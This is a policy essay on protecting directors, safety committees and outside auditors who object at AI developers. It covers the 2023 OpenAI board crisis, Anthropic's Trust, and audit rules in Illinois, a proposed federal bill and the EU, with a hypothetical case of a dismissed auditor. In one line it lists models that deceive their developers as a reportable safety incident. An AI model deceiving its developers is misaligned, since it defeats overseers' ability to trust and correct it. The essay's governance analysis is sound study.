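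The evidence conflicts on whether directors are rewarded for objecting. Jiang and colleagues found that objectors gained 0.15 more seats at other companies over the next three years than other directors on the same board. But Du and colleagues found that objectors gained fewer new seats than other directors and lost more seats overall. Ma and Khanna's 2013 paper also reported that objectors were more likely to stop being directors altogether, at an estimated cost of over 10% of their annual income.

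The comparison within boards is better, because a director at a troubled company may lose opportunities whether or not they object. Jiang and colleagues also had more cases, 859 disputed proposals against 138 critical opinions in the other study. Even so, the gain they found was small and came entirely from directors who were little known or held no other seats. Du and colleagues suggest that companies might not reward objectors, even though investors seem to value them, because controlling shareholders often decide who joins the board and may prefer someone less demanding.

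Directors risked removal by objecting, but, like auditors, they also had a legal reason to object. Among independent directors whose companies the regulator had punished, 44% were penalized themselves. Jiang and colleagues estimated that dissenting on a related proposal cut that risk to about 31%. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* found that Chinese directors became more likely to vote against management after seeing the regulator punish another director in their network for negligence.

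The money at stake was modest. The average director earned about 51,600 yuan a year, or $6,800. An 11-point lower chance of another three-year term would cost a dissenter about 17,000 yuan in expected pay. If each extra seat elsewhere paid the same and lasted three years, the 0.15 extra seats would be worth about 23,000 yuan. Hardly any directors dissented, even though on these figures the gain would roughly offset the loss. Official pay leaves out perks, however, and the gain in seats is disputed.

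Loyalty may do more than pay to keep directors from dissenting. Directors who shared a home town, university, employer or military unit with the company's leaders dissented less than others on the same board. Directors who ran companies of their own also dissented less, and lawyers dissented most. Protecting directors' seats would do little to change these sympathies.

Evidence from Chinese boards also may not apply to AI developers. The state controlled many of the companies, and most of the disputes concerned investments, deals with related companies, accounts or appointments. Khanna and Ma think objections may be rarer in China than elsewhere, because companies that must disclose dissent try harder to settle it first.

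### Giving outsiders a say over the seat

If directors defer to whoever can reappoint them, one remedy is to give someone else a share of that power. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, propose this for companies where one shareholder controls most of the votes. That shareholder normally decides whether an independent director joins the board and stays on it, so the director has little reason to protect other investors.

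Bebchuk and Hamdani would let public investors decide, or at least strongly influence, whether some directors are elected or retained. These "enhanced-independence" directors would examine decisions in which the controlling shareholder's interests conflict with everyone else's. The rest of the board could stay the same. Bebchuk and Hamdani helped reform Israeli company law along these lines, and Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) develop the idea further.

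Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes and wants the company to buy another business the founder owns. A director opposes the price, and the founder tries to vote her out. Investors holding 70% of the remaining votes want to keep her, but that is only 28% of all votes, so she loses. If removing her also required a majority of the outside investors' votes, she would stay.

A veto over removal mainly addresses the chilling effect, since the director knows the founder alone cannot punish her. To stop the founder from choosing someone agreeable in the first place, the outside investors also need a say in appointments.

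Investors have a financial reason to protect a director who objects when a founder overpays for a business. They would be less reliable protectors of a director who objects on safety grounds, because they lose money when a profitable AI model is delayed. The people protecting that director's seat would need some other reason to value the objection. A nonprofit board that elects its own members doesn't answer to investors, and OpenAI had such a board in 2023.

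### The OpenAI board crisis

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members and controlled the company. Three of them worked there: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

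In October, Toner and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which it linked to corner-cutting by competitors, with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of its Claude model. The comparison was an adverse judgment of OpenAI by one of its directors, though she made it as an academic.

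Sam Altman complained to Helen Toner, an OpenAI director, about a paper she had co-written that criticized the company. According to The New York Times, he told colleagues that the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while US regulators were investigating it, and that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Senior figures at OpenAI then discussed whether she should leave the board.

Toner later said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out. The New Yorker reported that directors compared notes and concluded that Altman had misrepresented to them what other directors thought about removing her. A person familiar with Altman's thinking told the magazine that he admitted handling the attempt to remove her clumsily but denied trying to manipulate the board.

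On 17 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Their public statement said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. Brockman resigned from the company the same day.

The four had the legal authority to do this, but they could not keep the company running without its staff. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

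Within five days, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and joined two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their seats back, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

No shareholder could have voted Toner and McCauley out, and they had about as much formal protection as directors can have. They left because the company might have lost its employees if they had stayed. The usual protections, such as a fixed term or a rule against dismissal without cause, would not have helped them.

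### Was it about safety?

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's removal for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board that month.

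Toner explained her reasons more fully in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information for years, that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor and Summers publicly rejected her and McCauley's criticisms and pointed to WilmerHale's findings.

These accounts overlap, because a board that cannot trust what the chief executive tells it about safety has a problem with both trust and safety, even if no particular product prompted the dismissal. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a long memo he had written for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. The memo supports the directors' claim that they acted because of concerns about honesty, though it relied heavily on material from one other executive.

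WilmerHale had access to evidence that outsiders did not, but its client was a board formed as part of the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the directors' complaints.

This one case shows that the power to dismiss a chief executive does not always protect the directors who use it. It cannot show how often directors who object lose their seats, or even that these three lost theirs for objecting on safety grounds. D'Angelo cast the same vote and kept his seat. Dismissing a popular chief executive without warning is also far more drastic than voting against a launch. Directors who had explained themselves better, prepared a successor and spoken to staff and investors first might have kept their seats.

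Later directors who doubt the chief executive's word could still hesitate to object, because they now know that most of the staff may take the other side, particularly when employees' shares depend on the outcome.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became chair and the committee gained the power to delay a release over safety concerns. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 addressed their letter to this committee.

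The committee's present position rests largely on terms that OpenAI accepted in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change because they oversee charities. In return for not doing so, they required several protections:

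- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Kolter, as chair, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he can observe the company's board meetings.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
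- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These terms give the committee considerable power but do less to protect its members. The Foundation's board chooses its own directors and decides who serves on its committees. The terms the attorneys general announced did not guarantee members a fixed period in office or require a reason for removing one. When they took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If Kolter halted an important release, nearly all the people who could replace him would also be responsible for the business he had interrupted.

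The duty to notify the attorneys general of significant changes might make the board hesitate to replace a committee member, but it is unclear whether replacing one member would count. A requirement to tell them about any removal, with a statement from the departing member, would be easier to enforce. UK auditors must write a similar statement when they leave.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

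Anthropic's trustees are more independent of management than OpenAI's committee is. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose new trustees in consultation with the company. A special share lets them elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the company filed before going public. Anthropic completed its public offering in November, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

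A director elected by the trustees can oppose a launch without fearing that management or investors will vote them out. The other directors have less protection, because Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on those directors' seats. That percentage stays the same however many shares the company sells. The founders' share lapses once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days, while the trustees' share has no expiry date (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

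The trustees' own seats are less secure. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, trustees served one-year terms and elected their successors. Under those rules, a trustee who clashed with the others could lose their seat within a year, although management could not simply dismiss them. Anthropic also said at the time that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

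Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The employees have a separate class of shares with votes only on certain matters. The founders need the employees' agreement, which is some protection. But at OpenAI, the chief executive's supporters among the staff forced the directors out, and a similar alliance at Anthropic would have a formal way to overrule the Trust.

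| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members? | The Foundation's board | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
| Who can remove them? | The Foundation's board | Fellow trustees can decline to re-elect them, under the 2023 terms |
| What can it do? | Halt a release | Elect and remove most directors |
| Who could overrule it? | The Foundation's board | Founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the filing |
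| What have attorneys general required? | The terms of October 2025 | Nothing comparable |

State attorneys general had less opportunity to set terms for Anthropic because it has always been a company and had no charity to convert. Its directors have a different protection because it is listed on the stock market. A listed US company must announce when a director resigns or declines to stand again because of a disagreement with the company, and must give the director a chance to reply publicly. This rule does not cover Anthropic's trustees.

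The Trust can also act only indirectly. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop a release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, which could take longer than the launch.

The trustees also need to recognise when to intervene. In late October 2026, one of the five seats was empty and the others were held by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz sees them as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees without technical experience may depend on Anthropic's staff, who can lose their jobs, to tell them that something is wrong.

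Investors without votes could still put pressure on the trustees. Most of Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. But Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock at the time of the public sale, and that Anthropic could still request another $10 billion in financing from Google, subject to conditions. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, and its job offers helped bring Altman back.

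## What do AI audit rules say about replacing an auditor?

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which should keep directors, trustees, regulators and the public informed about safety problems. The law, SB 315, sets detailed rules on who may do the audit and what the report must cover, but none on what happens if the developer drops the auditor before the report is ready.

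### What Illinois requires

The audit rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Illinois General Assembly set these terms:

- The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of advanced models. It does not need a licence.
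- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results.
- The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make it work on the premises and restrict copying and note-taking.
- The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework and transparency rules, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the audit's methods, name the people involved, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.
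- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The audit mainly tests whether the developer has kept its promises, rather than whether its models are safe. Each developer writes its own framework, a published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, so a developer that promised little could pass while a competitor with a stricter plan failed. An auditor could still easily find something embarrassing, such as a model released without the promised tests.

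The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear what the ban covers beyond shareholdings. It might not apply to an audit firm that also sells consulting to the developer. The ban on paying for results does not cover an auditor's hope of being rehired the next year.

### Dropping the auditor in Illinois

The developer selects the auditor, and in practice will probably pay it. US rules require independent directors to choose the auditors of listed companies' accounts, but the Act has no such requirement for AI audits. An executive could therefore choose the auditor even if the audit might delay that executive's product.

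The Act doesn't prohibit a developer from replacing its auditor before the auditor reports, so the developer could presumably do so whenever the contract allowed. The Act also doesn't require the developer to disclose or explain a replacement.

The state might be able to fix part of this without a new law. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the emergency management agency every year, and update it when the information materially changes. Under the Act, the statement must include owners, addresses and contacts, as well as "all the information required by the Agency". If the agency added the auditor's name to the form, a developer that changed auditors would probably have to update its statement. The agency would then know about the change, though not the reason for it.

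Unfinished findings have even less protection. The duty to publish starts when the developer receives the audit report, and a draft or a warning in a meeting probably would not count as one. The Act neither requires a dismissed auditor to inform the state nor gives it a right to publish, and the developer can bind the auditor to confidentiality.

A former auditor could use the public channel for reporting "critical safety incidents", but that term mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic damage and models that deceive their developers. Skipped tests would not qualify. The Act's whistleblower rules protect the developer's employees but not its auditor.

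Two other provisions might make a developer hesitate. One forbids the developer from making materially misleading statements about how well it has complied with its framework. A developer that dismissed an auditor for finding a breach would take a legal risk by claiming full compliance afterwards. However, the Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and a favourable report from a second auditor would help the developer argue its statement was reasonable.

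Under the other provision, a developer that has no audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue above $500 million, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer might rather pay that than publish a damaging report, although the missing report would attract attention. Hiring a more lenient auditor in time would avoid both the fine and the attention.

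### The federal proposals

Congress is considering rules that would give auditors more protection. The main proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the bill develops one part of their earlier discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

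Neither is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, and it had gone no further by October.

The bill has two levels of scrutiny. Developers that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need an annual compliance audit, on nearly the same terms as in Illinois. The developer would again choose the auditor, and the bill has no rule on replacing one. Fines would be much heavier than in Illinois because each day of a violation would count as a separate violation. A developer that went 60 days without a required audit could owe up to $60 million.

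The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge both whether the developer follows its own plan and whether its safeguards are adequate. The developer would still select the verifier, and the bill provides no source of payment other than the developer. It also has no clause on dismissing a verifier, disclosing a change of verifier, or preserving unfinished findings.

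But the verifier would report directly to a new Commerce Department official. At least every six months, it would send its report to the official and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not bury the final report after reading it. The verifier would have to describe any limits on its access. It would have seven days to send a further report if it decided an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

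After each regular report, the developer would have to give the official the verifier's name and contact details. The government would therefore learn about a replacement, though perhaps months later and without an explanation. The official could order an extra assessment at any time, including one to check earlier findings.

The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules also give verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The June draft had no such exception, so a verifier could have lost its licence over a danger it had reported.

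The bill's protection from lawsuits is less helpful. If an assessed model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so the verifier would risk less by being too lenient. The protection doesn't appear to cover a developer's lawsuit over a critical report when no catastrophe has happened, though such a lawsuit is more likely to make a verifier soften its findings.

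The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one this provision is meant to block. If Congress passed the bill soon, it could end the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit took place. Auditors of developers too small for a licensed verifier would gain little protection, because the federal compliance audit has the same gap.

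Regulators could fill that gap without another vote in Congress. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write detailed rules for verifiers within 180 days, and those could include a duty to report a dismissal. Regulators have less scope to add such a duty to the rules for ordinary compliance audits.

### Europe, California and New York

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

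The developer chooses the evaluator. In its report on the model to the EU's AI Office, it must explain the choice and include any available reports from evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If it used no outside evaluator, it must justify that. The rules do not specify who pays or cover dropping an evaluator partway through. A developer that dropped one evaluator and hired another could explain why it chose the second without mentioning the first, and the first evaluator's unfinished report would probably not count as available.

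California and New York don't require an independent audit. Illinois has the only enacted law that does, according to the list of US laws on outside verification, as of October 2026, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. California passed two related laws in September. One lets the state approve organisations as verifiers, but developers don't have to hire them. The other requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

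Connecticut has a voluntary pilot scheme with up to five approved verifiers. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This makes a favourable opinion more valuable, which gives companies more reason to look for a verifier who will give one.

### A month before the report

To compare these rules, imagine that a very large developer hires an audit firm called Alder in 2029. Alder's report is due on 30 November. In October, Alder tells the developer that it will report a serious breach, because the developer released two models without running tests that its own framework required. On 31 October, the developer ends Alder's contract and hires another firm, Birch. Birch accepts the argument that other tests were an adequate substitute. In December, it signs a report finding substantial compliance.

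The developer has time to remove the auditor partly because fair audits give companies advance warning. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting a company correct errors in draft findings and respond to preliminary conclusions. This should make reports more accurate, but the developer also learns of adverse findings before the report is final.

| Rules | What the public would learn | What the government would learn |
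|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Birch's findings, in redacted form, and who did its audit | The same |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The same as in Illinois | The same, plus an unredacted copy |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Birch's findings, in redacted form | Birch's findings and name, and possibly a warning from Alder |
| EU Code | Possibly a summary of the developer's report | Birch's report and why the developer chose Birch |
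| California and New York | Nothing, because no audit is due | Nothing, because no audit is due |

In Illinois, readers could detect a change of auditor by checking which firm signed the previous year's report. But in the first year there would be no earlier report to check, and a new name would not show whether the developer had changed auditors in January or a month before the deadline.

If Alder had sent a favourable assessment in May and decided in October that the safeguards were no longer adequate, the FRONTIER Act would require it to tell the government within seven days. Nothing in the bill ends that duty when the developer dismisses the verifier, so Alder would probably still have to report the change. If Alder had never submitted an assessment, it would have no earlier finding to correct. It could still report violations of the verification rules to the attorney general, but the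 bill does not require it to.

A verifier that feared dismissal could also delay the seven-day limit by continuing to describe its concerns as preliminary, because the seven days start only when it decides that the earlier finding is wrong.

Skipped tests might not trigger the duty. The June draft required a new report whenever a finding that a model conformed to its framework stopped being valid, but the FRONTIER Act dropped that trigger. The duty would apply only if Alder concluded that the safeguards themselves were inadequate, that its earlier recommendations no longer went far enough, or that something the developer had told the government was now inaccurate or misleading.

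If officials later became suspicious, they might struggle to recover Alder's work. The bill requires developers and verifiers to keep reports and supporting materials for five years after an assessment is complete, but it has no clear rule for unfinished assessments.

### Inspecting the auditors

An inspector could deal with Birch's leniency, which is half of the problem in this example. Brundage and colleagues propose an AI equivalent of the PCAOB, a nonprofit that would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. It could inspect an audit by having another firm repeat it with the same access. If Birch knew this could happen, it would have more to fear from approving a weak excuse.

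If inspectors repeated one audit in five at random, Birch would have an 80% chance of avoiding a check. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes adding checks of high-stakes evaluations and those that attract credible complaints. Inspectors could also check every audit that follows a late change of auditor. There are so few large developers that this would take few inspections, but the inspectors would first need to know about the change.

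Brundage and colleagues separately propose that an oversight body run a public website listing each developer's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions, and update it whenever something important changes. In the example, Birch's name would replace Alder's in early November. Journalists and investors could then ask why, weeks before Birch published anything.

An inspection body would do less for Alder. It could discipline Birch for a poor audit, but Alder would still have lost the client, and other auditors would notice. If it reviewed only completed audits, it would never see Alder's findings, so it would also need the power to examine abandoned ones and a rule that auditors keep their papers. Any benefit might also be temporary, since the PCAOB's arrival in company auditing did not reduce opinion shopping for long.

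The inspector could itself come under pressure, because whoever controls accreditation can put an auditor out of business. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues want several governments to be able to appoint and remove the inspector's board members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The FRONTIER Act would instead let an official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce license verifiers. A government that wanted good news about American AI could then threaten to take away a strict verifier's licence.

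### When the evidence is missing

A developer can also obstruct an audit without dismissing anyone, by withholding records until the auditor runs out of time. The November 2026 paper proposes letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a proper result, so that a developer cannot pass by hiding information. The evaluator would record the evidence it needs before testing begins, and an arbitrator could make binding decisions on disputed requests.

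This works only if a finding of insufficient evidence has serious enough consequences for the developer. If a developer expects a 60% chance of failing when it cooperates, and failure would cost it $50 million in delayed sales, cooperating has an expected cost of $30 million. If customers and regulators largely ignore a finding of insufficient evidence, so that it costs only $10 million, the developer would do better to withhold the records. The paper leaves these consequences to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers.

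An auditor worried about being replaced might also report insufficient evidence when it has enough to fail the developer, because the client would object less. The paper limits this by requiring evaluators to explain what evidence was missing and how that affected their conclusions.

Its larger protection is a central fund, similar to Koivula and Tlaie's, that would choose evaluators and pay them from compulsory fees. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick the replacement. Under this system, the developer in the example could not have replaced Alder with Birch on its own.

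The fund would pay evaluators in stages, including one payment for delivering a package of evidence that others can inspect. If Alder had reached that stage before leaving, its successor would have the evidence about the skipped tests. A panel of other evaluators could settle disputed findings, and unresolved issues would stay in the assessment record. Most of the bodies needed for this don't exist yet, and compulsory fees would need legislation.

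A developer could adopt one protection from the paper's examples much sooner by placing its audit contract in a trust like the one through which Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust, rather than Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and a separate group of trustees with fixed terms must agree before it ends one. The board still relies on Meta to top up the money, so the trustees can protect a member during a contract but cannot guarantee funds for the next one.

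Even without a fund or trust, lawmakers could make "insufficient evidence" the official result for any year in which a developer dropped its auditor before the report, unless the outgoing auditor filed its findings with the regulator. A developer with a good reason to change auditors would then have to let the old one finish or explain the change. The developer in the example would gain much less from hiring Birch, because Birch's favourable report could not replace Alder's missing one.
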